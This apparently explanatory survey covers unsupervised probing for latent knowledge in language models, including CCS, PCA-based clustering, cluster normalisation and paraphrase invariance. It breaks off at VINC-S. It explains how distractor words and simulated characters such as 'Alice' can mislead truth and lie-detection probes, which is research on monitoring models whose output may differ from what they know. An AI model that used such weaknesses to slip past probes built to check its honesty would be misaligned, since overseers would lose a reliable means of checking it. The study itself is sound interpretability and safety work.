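# Constraints beyond negation consistency for finding latent knowledge in language models

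## How negation consistency works and why it does not single out knowledge

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) reads answers to yes-or-no questions from a language model's internal computations, without using the text the model writes or a list of correct answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a way to find latent knowledge, meaning what a model has learned about the world and can use, whether or not its output shows it.

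A model's output can differ from its knowledge. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained on human ratings may produce errors that the raters miss. Labels are of limited use for finding these differences, because nobody has reliable answers to many of the most important questions, and a human's answer records what the human believes, which may not be what the model has learned. CCS avoids labels by relying on negation consistency, a property that knowledge ought to have. Negation consistency requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to one, so a model that gives a statement a probability of 0.9 ought to give its negation 0.1.

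Burns and colleagues expected that few features in a model besides truth would satisfy negation consistency. A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no labelling of the questions can satisfy it, and built datasets on which CCS found something other than the right answers. Researchers have since looked for further constraints to narrow the search: clustering the activations, invariance to wording, logical consistency across related statements, labels that predict one another, and simplicity. How much any of these can help depends on how negation consistency alone fails.

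### Activations, probes and contrast pairs

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. CCS uses the vector at the last token, where the computation can draw on the whole text. φ(x) denotes this vector for a text x.

A probe is a small classifier that reads some property of the text off this vector. CCS normally uses a linear one, which multiplies every number in the vector by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through the sigmoid function σ to get a score between 0 and 1:

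p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

The weights θ define a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far along that direction the text's activations lie. The working assumption is that if a model represents whether statements are true, some direction separates the true ones from the false ones.

To train such a probe, a researcher normally needs labelled texts and, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out, a concept defined clearly enough to label them by. CCS replaces the labels with contrast pairs. A contrast pair is two texts that ask the same question but give opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Call the "Yes" text x⁺ and the "No" text x⁻. One is true and the other is false, so their scores should be opposite, even if the researcher doesn't know which is which. Other opposites also work, such as "positive"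 and "negative" for the sentiment of a film review.

The two texts differ in truth, but they differ far more obviously in their last word. Without normalisation, a probe could score every "Yes" text 1 and every "No" text 0. Its scores would be perfectly opposite but useless, because it would mark "Yes" as the correct answer to every question. Burns and colleagues therefore normalise the activations. They subtract the average over all "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and the average over all "No" texts from each "No" text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one coordinate averages 7 over the "Yes" texts and 3 over the "No" texts, and that the cat question gives 7.5 and 2.8. Subtraction leaves 0.5 and −0.2. This removes the gap of 4 that came from the endings and leaves only how each text differs from the average for its ending.

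Subtracting each group's average may not remove the ending completely. In *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, Huben (2022) considered a noisy signal, such as a coordinate that is +1 for "Yes" texts and −1 for "No" texts but has the wrong sign a tenth of the time. The "Yes" average is then 0.8, so subtraction leaves a typical "Yes" text at 0.2 and a typical "No" text at −0.2. A classifier that uses only the sign still recovers the ending nine times in ten. Burns replied that in practice the method did not seem to find such features.

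### The loss, worked on one pair

Training adjusts θ and b to make a penalty, the loss, as small as possible. For each contrast pair the CCS loss is the sum of a consistency term and a confidence term:

consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

Suppose a probe scores the cat question 0.95 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "No". The consistency term is (0.95 − 0.95)² = 0 and the confidence term is 0.05² = 0.0025, so the total loss for the pair is 0.0025. If a probe scored both texts 0.9, in effect classifying both as true, the consistency term would be 0.64 and the confidence term 0.81. The confidence term is needed because a probe that scores every text 0.5 is perfectly consistent but doesn't distinguish true texts from false ones. The confidence term gives that probe a loss of 0.25 on every pair.

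To get an answer from the trained probe, Burns and colleagues average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which are two estimates of the same probability. An average above 0.5 counts as a yes. In the example both estimates are 0.95, so the answer is yes.

If the scores are swapped, so that the "Yes" text gets 0.05 and the "No" text 0.95, the probe classifies "cats are mammals" as false, but the loss for the pair is still 0.0025. Burns and colleagues knew that the loss cannot distinguish a probe from one that gives the opposite answers. In their evaluations, they used whichever of the two readings was more accurate on the test set. They also described how one might choose between them without labels, using conjunctions. If two statements have opposite truth values, "both are true" must be false.

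The method worked fairly well on the models of 2022. Burns and colleagues tested it on six models and ten datasets, leaving one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of those datasets. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for any bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe with access to the labels. Burns and colleagues also put a string of absurd answers before each question to mislead the model. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, since the prefix did little harm to the other models. A prefix of correct answers also had much the same effect, so it is unclear what the drop measures.

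### Any labelling can reach the lowest loss

Swapping the two scores for any one question does not change the loss, even if the scores for every other question stay the same. A probe can therefore have a low loss while classifying statements about cats correctly and statements about arithmetic incorrectly.

Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Let h be any rule at all that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. Their Theorem 1 is that the probe with p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q) has the lowest possible loss, and that its averaged answer to each question is h(q). The proof is substitution. Here are four questions with labels from a coin toss:

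| Question | Label h | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 0 | 0 | 1 | [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 | min{0, 1}² = 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 1 | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | min{1, 0}² = 0 |
| Is grass green? | 1 | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | min{1, 0}² = 0 |
| Is the Moon larger than the Earth? | 0 | 0 | 1 | [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 | min{0, 1}² = 0 |

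The loss is 0 in every row for the same reason. Since 1 − (1 − h) = h, the consistency term is always [h − h]² = 0. Since h is either 0 or 1, one of the two scores is always 0, so the confidence term is also 0. The coin-toss probe gets the questions about cats and arithmetic wrong and still has a loss of 0. A probe that answered all four questions correctly with scores of 0.95 and 0.05 would have a loss of 0.0025 on each, so by the loss alone the coin-toss probe is better.

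Theorem 2 covers real probes, whose scores are not exactly 0 or 1. It shows that for any probe and any labelling of the questions, there is another probe with exactly the same loss that gives that labelling. The second probe replaces both scores s with 1 − s on every question where the original probe disagrees with the labelling. The theorem requires a small change to the loss, because the original confidence term rewards scores near 0 but not scores near 1. Under the original loss, a probe forced to give one constant score does best at 0.4. Farquhar and colleagues change the confidence term to min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}², which treats scores near 0 and scores near 1 alike.

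Both theorems show only that certain probes exist, and Farquhar and colleagues are explicit about the limits of this. A linear probe can only use information that lies along some direction in the activations, and a coin-toss labelling may have no such direction. Even if it does, training might never find it. CCS could therefore still find knowledge in practice, but the loss gives no reason to expect this, because knowledge does not achieve a lower loss than anything else. Any success has to come from the model, the prompt, the training procedure or the restriction to linear probes.

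### Which feature training finds

In later tests, the consistency term of the loss, which expresses negation consistency, contributed less to accuracy than the confidence term, which was included to close a loophole. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on Llama-2-7b with the full loss and with each term alone. On film reviews, the full loss gave 87% accuracy, the confidence term alone 81%, and the consistency term alone 60%. On Amazon product reviews, the figures were 93%, 94% and 67%.

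Their explanation is geometrical. To push scores towards 0 or 1 without simply inflating the weights, a probe has to point in a direction along which the activations vary a lot. The confidence term therefore pulls the probe towards salient features, meaning those that account for much of the variation in the activations. When the researcher has built the contrast pairs well, truth is often among the most salient differences left after normalisation, and CCS finds it.

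This fits the 2022 results. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most, without using probability or negation. Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences between the two halves of each pair and got 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues later found that CCS and PCA agree on individual questions more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would.

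If salience decides what the probe finds, adding a salient feature unrelated to the right answer should draw the probe to that feature instead. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three experiments. In each, they compared an ordinary prompt with a modified one, using PCA, k-means (a standard clustering method), and CCS probes trained from 50 random starting points. Their main model was Chinchilla-70B, a large model from 2022. They repeated the experiments on T5-11B and on T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions.

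In the bluntest experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added random words to prompts for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They split the reviews at random into halves and added "Banana" to the end of every prompt in one half and "Shed" to every prompt in the other. Both texts of a contrast pair carried the same word, but its effect did not fully cancel out because the activations also reflect how the word combines with the answer before it. With ordinary prompts on Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods classified the reviews well. With the added words, their accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. PCA and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, and so did a substantial share of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights.

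The added words did not always have this effect. On a task of naming the topic of a text, the correct choice remained more prominent in Chinchilla's activations than the added word, and PCA and k-means still did well. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected by the added words than the other two models, though some of its CCS probes detected them. These exceptions fit the salience account quite well.

The next experiment used more realistic text than prompts ending in "Banana". The modified prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and stated after each review whether Alice thought it was positive or negative. Farquhar and colleagues assigned her opinions at random. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment, and this time the CCS probes mostly agreed with one another. A single mention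 of her opinion was enough to produce this pattern in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but it took several in T5-FLAN-XXL.

In the last of the three, Alice's opinion never appeared next to the question. The task was to choose the topic of a short text from two options, and half of the texts were about companies. The prompt began with worked examples in which Alice answered correctly, except about companies, where she gave the wrong answer because she dislikes capitalism. A new text followed. A probe that tracked the correct topic would be accurate on all the texts, while one that tracked Alice's answer would be accurate on all but those about companies. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes showed the second pattern, which ordinary failure cannot explain.

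This experiment provides weaker evidence than the other two. PCA and k-means stayed accurate on companies, although a plot of the activations showed four groups of texts, divided by the correct choice and by whether the text concerned a company. T5-FLAN-XXL stayed accurate with both prompts. T5-11B did poorly even with the ordinary prompt, apparently because its probes distinguished companies from everything else.

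### Distractor features and persona features

Farquhar and colleagues warn that they do not know whether the probes in the Alice experiments found a representation of what Alice believes. When the prompt states her opinion outright, each text contains two sentiment words, hers and the answer at the end. A probe that only checked whether the two words matched would score "positive" high when Alice thought the review positive and low when she did not, and its scores would be identical to those of a probe that tracked her opinion. This explanation does not apply to the experiment with companies, because the prompt states no opinion on the new text. But a probe there could still be reading the correct topic and reversing it for companies, without using any representation of Alice.

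The caveat matters because distractor features and persona features are different, and a remedy for one may not fix the other. A distractor feature is a pattern in the data that is unrelated to truth but that a probe can learn instead, such as "Banana" versus "Shed" or a match between two words. A persona feature tracks what some simulated person or character would say is true. Both are truth-like features in the sense that they can satisfy negation consistency.

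Further constraints seem able to rule out distractor features. Whether a prompt ends in "Banana" does not depend on what the question means, so a labelling based on it should be inconsistent across rewordings of the question and across logically related questions. Persona features are harder to exclude, because a character's beliefs can be consistent. If a character called Alice thinks that whales are fish, she will also deny that whales are not fish, and she will give the same answer however the question is worded. Farquhar and colleagues speculated in 2023 that new consistency requirements would remove trivial distractors like "Banana" and "Shed" but not simulated beliefs.

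There is also reason to expect many persona features, because a model can more easily predict text by people of every political and religious persuasion if it represents what each of them takes to be true. A commenter on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, an online post about odd combinations of features in activations, argues that it is useful for a model to track what is true according to Alice, whereas a combination of truth with the word "banana" has no obvious use. Burns hoped that there would be only a handful of truth-like features and that a little extra information would pick out the right one, but Huben thought there could be hundreds that partly disagree in complicated ways.

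Both worries remain with newer models. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that salient features other than truth still mislead unsupervised methods on Llama 3.1. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* that many existing lie-detection probes fail to flag falsehoods when a model plays a character with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist.

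Any constraint added to negation consistency therefore needs two separate tests, one for whether it excludes distractor features and one for whether it excludes persona features. High accuracy on an ordinary benchmark does not establish either. Huben objected that the 2022 results of Burns and colleagues measured agreement with the correct answers, which is a measure of latent knowledge only if the model's knowledge and the correct answers coincide. A probe that follows a well-informed character will score well on questions that the character gets right. The distractor test requires data in which an irrelevant pattern is salient and independent of truth. For the persona test, researchers need questions that the character gets wrong and the model demonstrably knows the answer to.

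## Clustering the activations

If salience largely decides what a CCS probe finds, a researcher can drop the CCS loss and search for the most salient feature directly. Standard clustering methods do this and are nearly as accurate as CCS on ordinary data. They also fail on much the same data as CCS, since the most salient feature may be an irrelevant pattern. To avoid this, *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) clusters contrast pairs by what the two halves of a pair share, such as the word "Banana", and removes the effect of that shared pattern before training a probe.

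### Splitting the pairs into two groups

Burns and colleagues called their PCA method contrastive representation clustering via the top principal component, or CRC-TPC. Each question gives one difference vector, which is the normalised activations of the "Yes" text minus those of the "No" text. The answer depends on whether this vector's projection onto the top principal component is positive or negative.

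K-means groups the difference vectors into two clusters. It starts with two provisional centres, assigns each vector to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Reducing the variation within clusters increases the variation between them, so k-means also tends to find salient features. Farquhar and colleagues found that PCA and k-means performed similarly in all their experiments. Like CCS, PCA and k-means don't determine which of their two groups means "yes".

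Neither method has an explicit rule about negation. PCA rewards negation consistency all the same, as Emmons (2023), in *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search*, showed with a derivation credited to Nora Belrose. Take any direction in the space of activations, and let A and B be the positions of the "Yes" text and the "No" text along it. CRC-TPC looks for the direction with the greatest variance of A − B, and a standard identity breaks this variance into three terms:

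Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

Because normalisation has made the averages of A and B zero, Var(A) is the average of A², and Cov(A, B) is the average of AB. The first two terms are large when the texts lie far from zero, which corresponds to confident scores. The third adds to the total when AB is negative, meaning the two halves of a pair lie on opposite sides of zero, as negation consistency requires. In *VINC-S*, EleutherAI (2024) derived the same result for whole activation vectors and concluded that CRC-TPC is better justified than it first appears.

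All three terms grow with the square of the distances, so PCA can select a strong direction over a consistent one. Four invented directions illustrate this:

| Direction | Positions of the two halves | Var(A) + Var(B) | −2Cov(A, B) | Var(A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Opposite, at ±1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Topic of the question | Equal, at ±1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Faint but consistent | Opposite, at ±0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
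| Strong but inconsistent | Unrelated, at ±2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The topic drops out because it is the same in both halves. The faint direction is as consistent as truth but has a hundredth of the variance. PCA would select the last direction, even though one half's position along it gives no information about the other's.

On the 2022 data this weakness hardly mattered. Emmons calculated that CRC-TPC and a close relative reached about 97% and 98% of the accuracy of CCS, and concluded that the contrast pairs account for most of CCS's performance. Earlier work on word meanings had also used differences. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues applied PCA to ten differences such as "she" minus "he" and found a direction that ordered words by gender.

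Even the small remaining gap may come from how each method sets the threshold between yes and no, rather than from consistency. CCS learns a constant b that moves the threshold, while CRC-TPC fixes it at zero. Emmons proposed checking this with AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random true item above a random false one, because it does not depend on a threshold.

Farquhar and colleagues cite the high agreement between CCS and PCA on individual questions as further evidence that the consistency condition contributes little. If two methods are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. In every case, CCS and PCA agreed more often than their accuracies would predict if their errors were independent. This evidence is only suggestive, because two methods that both tracked truth would also tend to miss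 the same difficult questions.

### CCS as an eigenproblem

How closely PCA matches CCS depends on where in the text the activations come from. Schouten and Bloem tested both methods on nine datasets with Llama-2-7b, reading the activations either at the answer word or at the full stop after it. At the full stop, CRC-TPC scored between 51% and 56% on three datasets where a typical CCS probe scored between 92% and 98%. A lower principal component was accurate on each of the three. The second scored 97% on statements about cities and 92% on Amazon reviews, and the fourth scored 94% on number comparisons. Schouten and Bloem suspect that the top component simply had high overall variance, like the last direction in the table above.

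To fix this, they drop the two variance terms and keep the covariance. This turns CCS into an eigenproblem, which means finding the directions that a matrix stretches without turning. These directions are called eigenvectors, and the amount of stretching along each is its eigenvalue. In the table's covariance column, truth has a value of 2 and the strong but inconsistent direction has a value of 0, so using the covariance alone ranks truth higher. On the three datasets where CRC-TPC failed at the full stop, this version scored 93%, 99% and 93%.

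The eigenproblem also needs no random starting weights. On one dataset of logical entailments, CCS probes trained from 30 starting points scored from 48% to 94% at the full stop, while the eigenproblem's single solution scored 89%. A second version divides by the total variance, so that a direction with low variance counts as much as one with high variance if it is equally consistent. The two versions performed about equally well.

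The eigenvalues also show whether a dataset isolates a single feature. On Amazon reviews, the first eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, and CCS worked reliably. On COPA, a dataset that asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, two were clearly larger than the rest, and CCS did little better than guessing. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples at the extremes of the first eigenvector and found that it tracked whether the proposed cause or effect was pleasant. For a premise about a host serving dinner, "His guests went hungry" lay at one end and "His guests were gracious" at the other. The second eigenvector predicted the correct answers with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS probe.

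This distractor occurred naturally in COPA, a standard dataset, where the two answers happened to differ in pleasantness. The eigenvalues showed that something besides truth was present, but someone had to read the examples to identify it and use the correct labels to confirm that the second eigenvector was better.

### How a shared word enters the difference

Pleasantness could mislead a probe because the two halves of a COPA pair differ in it. "Banana" is more puzzling, because it appears in both halves and should cancel out. CCS shouldn't learn it either, because a probe that detected "Banana" would give both halves the same score, which the consistency term penalises.

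The usual explanation uses the exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two things is true. Suppose the model has a direction for the exclusive-or of "the answer is positive" and "the last word is Banana":

| Last word | Half | Answer is "positive" | Last word is "Banana" | Exclusive-or | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | x⁺ | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Banana | x⁻ | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
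| Shed | x⁺ | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Shed | x⁻ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The exclusive-or averages 0.5 over the positive and negative texts separately, so ordinary normalisation subtracts 0.5 from every row. The two halves of each pair then lie on opposite sides of zero, and the last word determines which half is on which side. A probe along this direction is perfectly negation-consistent, but it separates the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews.

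Sam Marks and Rohin Shah debated on an online forum whether language models have such directions. Marks doubted that the "Banana" result was possible. Shah, a co-author of the paper that reported it, replied that a model with directions for two features will often also have one for their exclusive-or. Marks set out to refute this, but reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* that Shah was right.

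Marks took statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", together with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B detected almost perfectly whether a statement had exactly one of two features, the "Alice:" prefix and the word "not". This combination has no obvious use for predicting text.

Marks then centred the negated and unnegated statements separately, as CCS does with the two halves of a pair. A linear probe could no longer detect "not", but it could still detect the exclusive-or of "not" and "Alice", which the explanation of "Banana" requires. As a control, Marks shuffled the model's weights, and the exclusive-or probe then did no better than 75%. A probe can reach that score by detecting whether at least one of the two is present, which matches the exclusive-or in three of the four cases.

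Others had less success. One commenter probed a different model for the exclusive-or of "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews and got at most 75% accuracy, though probes for each feature alone exceeded 90%. Another reported that accuracy on Pythia-70m, a very small model, exceeded 75% only at the last layer and at one stage of training.

There is also no agreed explanation of why the directions exist. They may be useful for later computation, or they may be a side effect of interference. If the model uses some of the same components to compute two features, its representation of one will shift slightly when the other is present, and a probe can detect that shift if it is systematic. Interference should produce faint directions, which fits what Marks saw. The name and the word "not" appeared among the first three principal components, but their exclusive-or became visible only from about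 the sixth.

Clustering depends more on the size of the effect than on its cause. If the activations vary more with the combination of answer and word than with truth, a probe will find the word instead of truth.

### Normalising each cluster separately

Laurito and colleagues build on this explanation by treating the difference between the two halves of a pair as a sum of four parts: the answer word, the answer word combined with the distractor, truth, and truth combined with the distractor. Ordinary normalisation removes the first part because it is the same for every pair. The second part depends on the distractor, so subtracting the average over the whole dataset cannot remove it, but subtracting the average over only the "Banana" prompts can.

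Their method, cluster normalisation, has to find those prompts without a label for the distractor. It works in four steps.

1. Average the activations of the two halves of each pair. Every pair contains one "positive" and one "negative" ending, and one true and one false text, so these differences cancel. What the halves share, such as "Banana", remains.
2. Cluster the averages with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and works out the number of groups itself. Laurito and colleagues set the minimum cluster size to five.
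3. Normalise each cluster separately, using the cluster's own "Yes" and "No" averages, and divide by the standard deviation.
4. Train a CCS or CRC-TPC probe on the normalised activations as usual.

In an invented example, the difference vector of a pair has two coordinates. The first is truth, at +1 if "positive" is the correct answer and −1 if "negative" is. The second is the leak from the distractor, at −2 for "Banana" and +2 for "Shed". The four kinds of pair are equally common:

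| Pair | Truth, leak | Cluster average | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana, "positive" correct | +1, −2 | 0, −2 | +1, 0 |
| Banana, "negative" correct | −1, −2 | 0, −2 | −1, 0 |
| Shed, "positive" correct | +1, +2 | 0, +2 | +1, 0 |
| Shed, "negative" correct | −1, +2 | 0, +2 | −1, 0 |

Both coordinates average zero over the whole dataset, so ordinary normalisation changes nothing. The variance is 1 along truth and 4 along the leak, so PCA selects the leak and gets half the answers right. Centring each cluster separately reduces the variance along the leak to 0 and leaves the variance along truth at 1. PCA then selects truth and gets every answer right.

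### The cost when a cluster leans one way

The example works because "positive" is correct for exactly half of each cluster. Suppose instead that it is correct for 90% of the "Banana" pairs. The truth coordinate then averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 in that cluster. Centring moves the 90% from +1 to 0.2 and the other 10% from −1 to −1.8. The variance along truth falls from 1 to 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 1.8² = 0.36. A rival feature with a variance of 0.5 was less salient than truth before centring and is more salient after it. The 0.36 reflects centring alone, and cluster normalisation also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the variances again.

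Ordinary normalisation has the same problem when a whole dataset is unbalanced. Angsten and Hays (2023), in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, removed examples from two of the original datasets to unbalance them. CCS performed considerably worse once the split reached 20/80 on film reviews and 10/90 on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They point out that imbalance is likely in the uses that matter for safety. For example, the correct answer to whether a plan would be catastrophic should almost always be no. Balancing the data requires labels, which the method is supposed to work without.

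Clustering can also cause centring to remove truth, because a balanced dataset can contain unbalanced clusters. Small clusters can be unbalanced by chance. In a cluster of five pairs from a balanced dataset, the probability that all five have the same correct answer is 1 in 16, and centring then removes truth from that cluster entirely.

A more basic difficulty is that truth has the same form as the leak. Truth is an exclusive-or of the ending and something both halves of a pair share, as a commenter on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* noted. With film reviews, the halves share the review's sentiment, and a text is false when that sentiment and the ending differ. If HDBSCAN separated positive reviews from negative ones, every pair in a cluster would have the same correct ending, and centring would remove truth just as it removes "Banana".

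The method therefore works only if the clusters follow the distractor rather than the correct answer. Laurito and colleagues list this among its limitations. They assume that the average of the two halves carries no information about knowledge, and they say this seems to hold in practice but may need more investigation.

### Results with planted distractors

Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, mainly on Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained on 70% of each dataset and tested on the rest, with 50 probe fits per experiment. On the test data they used ordinary normalisation, because they wanted a direction that also works on data from outside the original clusters. The table gives average accuracies on the prompts with distractors, with a probe trained on the correct labels for comparison:

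| Distractor | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | CRC-TPC | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CRC-TPC | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

With random words, cluster normalisation took both methods from little better than guessing to fairly accurate, as the theory predicts. It closed more than half of the gap between CCS and the supervised probe. It also usually improved unsupervised methods on the five other models that Laurito and colleagues tried, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B.

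The results with Alice's opinion are harder to interpret. CCS improved a lot, but CRC-TPC hardly improved at all. Laurito and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing the distraction of her opinion, but they also report that few of the CCS probes on Mistral-7B followed her opinion without cluster normalisation, and that most were close to chance. Her opinion was more often a distraction on the other models, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had found. The benefit was also smaller than with random words, and on Phi-2 cluster normalisation made the probes worse.

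The experiment in which Alice gives wrong answers about companies did not replicate on any of the three models that Laurito and colleagues tried. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes identified companies correctly even with ordinary normalisation, and none had the near-zero accuracy expected of a probe that followed Alice. CRC-TPC got every company right. The prompt did affect the models' written answers, lowering their accuracy on companies from 96% to 39% for Mistral-7B and from 97% to 17% for Llama-3-8B.

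This result is encouraging for unsupervised probes, which recovered correct answers that the model had mostly stopped giving. It does not support cluster normalisation, since there was no distraction to remove. Laurito and colleagues suspect that model size explains the difference. Chinchilla, on which the original result was clearest, is ten times as large as Mistral-7B and may represent Alice's view more distinctly.

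All these figures come from the team that devised the method. Schouten and Bloem described it in 2025 but did not test it.

### A character who is wrong about one topic

The gains with Alice's stated opinion do not show that cluster normalisation can exclude a persona feature. Her opinion appears as a word in both halves of each pair, just as "Banana" does, so clustering can group the prompts by that word without needing any representation of what she believes. The companies experiment would have been a better test, but it produced no persona feature to exclude. Cluster normalisation made almost no difference when Laurito and colleagues told the model that the answers came from a careful Professor Smith.

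The answer is clearer in theory. Alice is right unless the text is about a company, in which case her answer is the opposite of the truth. Her answer is therefore the exclusive-or of truth and "this text is about a company". Laurito and colleagues describe this kind of combination, of truth with a shared feature, as the fourth part of the difference, and state that their method does not remove it.

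Suppose the model has a direction for Alice's view, and a pair's difference is +1.5 or −1.5 along it, compared with +1 or −1 along truth. The topic is the same in both halves of a pair, so HDBSCAN can put the company texts in their own cluster. If the correct answers in that cluster are evenly split, Alice's answers are too. Her coordinate then averages zero in the cluster, so centring doesn't change it. The same is true of the other texts. The variance therefore stays at 2.25 for her view and 1 for truth, so PCA selects her view.

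Unbalanced clusters do not help. If "Yes" is correct for 90% of the company texts, Alice, who is wrong about all of them, answers "Yes" for 10%. Centring then reduces the variance of both her view and truth to 36% of what it was. Centring cannot make a character's view less salient relative to truth if the character is wrong about everything in a cluster or right about everything in it.

The method could remove a cruder character who gave the same answer to every question in a cluster where the correct answers varied. But few sets of beliefs produce such uniform answers. Someone who thinks the Moon landings were fake, for example, will answer "yes" when asked whether they were staged and "no" when asked whether they happened.

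## Requiring the same answer across paraphrases and prompt templates

"Are whales mammals?" and "Do whales belong to the mammals?" have the same answer, so a feature that represents knowledge should score both versions about the same, a requirement called paraphrase invariance. This should help rule out distractor features that change with the wording, but not features that represent a character's consistent opinions. EleutherAI built paraphrase invariance into a probing method, VINC-S, and found little benefit.

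### How much the wording matters

Burns and colleagues already put each dataset's questions into 8 to 13 prompt templates, which are fixed texts with gaps for the question and the answer. They trained one probe on all the templates, normalising each template separately. The accuracy of CCS varied less across templates than that of the models' own answers. Its standard deviation averaged 3.2 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for the models' answers, or 6.1 after correction for bias.

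The CCS loss never compares a question's scores across templates, so it does not require them to agree. Farquhar and colleagues saw no major effect from training probes on several templates instead of one. Training on several was slightly better for some combinations of model and dataset and slightly worse for others.

They also tested how much a natural choice of prompt matters, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The default prompt gave a question and a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. A second prompt began by describing a Professor Smith who was told to interpret each question literally, research it carefully, avoid common myths and say "I have no comment" unless certain. A third kept the instructions but left out the professor. On Chinchilla-70B, the unsupervised methods were less accurate with the default prompt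 than with the other two, and the gap was largest for PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic on the two T5 models, and on T5-11B most results were no better than guessing.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detects knowledge should not depend on an instruction to read questions literally. This claim is a little too strong, since such an instruction can settle what an ambiguous question means. Laurito and colleagues inspected TruthfulQA by hand and found many ambiguous questions. When they repeated the experiment on that dataset, the results varied too much to support a conclusion.

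They therefore used CommonClaim, another dataset of true and false statements with many common misconceptions. These are the average accuracies on Mistral-7B:

| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRC-TPC | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CRC-TPC with cluster normalisation | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CCS | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Probe with labels | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

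Laurito and colleagues conclude that the prompt changes the knowledge feature itself, because the model simulates a better-informed speaker. The table also fits a simpler explanation, that the longer prompts may only make the same information more salient. The probe trained with labels is equally accurate with all three prompts, so the information is available each time. The model's written answers were no more accurate with the longer prompts (72% with the default prompt, 71% with the literal prompt and 65% with the professor prompt). For CRC-TPC, the literal prompt helped as much as the professor prompt, so the gain did not depend on naming a character.

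More recent experiments show that probes trained with labels can also depend on wording. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tests an "honesty direction" in five models fine-tuned on wrong answers. Its AUROC was at least 0.9997 in all five on the original TruthfulQA wording, but fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases of 106 held-out questions. This happened whether the paraphrases replaced individual words, changed the sentence structure, or came from translating the question into another language and back. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested four model families with several kinds of meaning-preserving rewording and concluded that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance to the text a model saw in pre-training.

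These results show that a probe can be nearly perfect on one wording and almost useless on another. That is a reason to want paraphrase invariance, but it doesn't show that a probe trained for invariance would find knowledge.

### How VINC-S works

VINC-S stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. EleutherAI took the idea of invariance from computer vision, where researchers train classifiers to give an image the same label after it is cropped or recoloured. Paraphrasing a statement similarly changes its wording but not its truth value.

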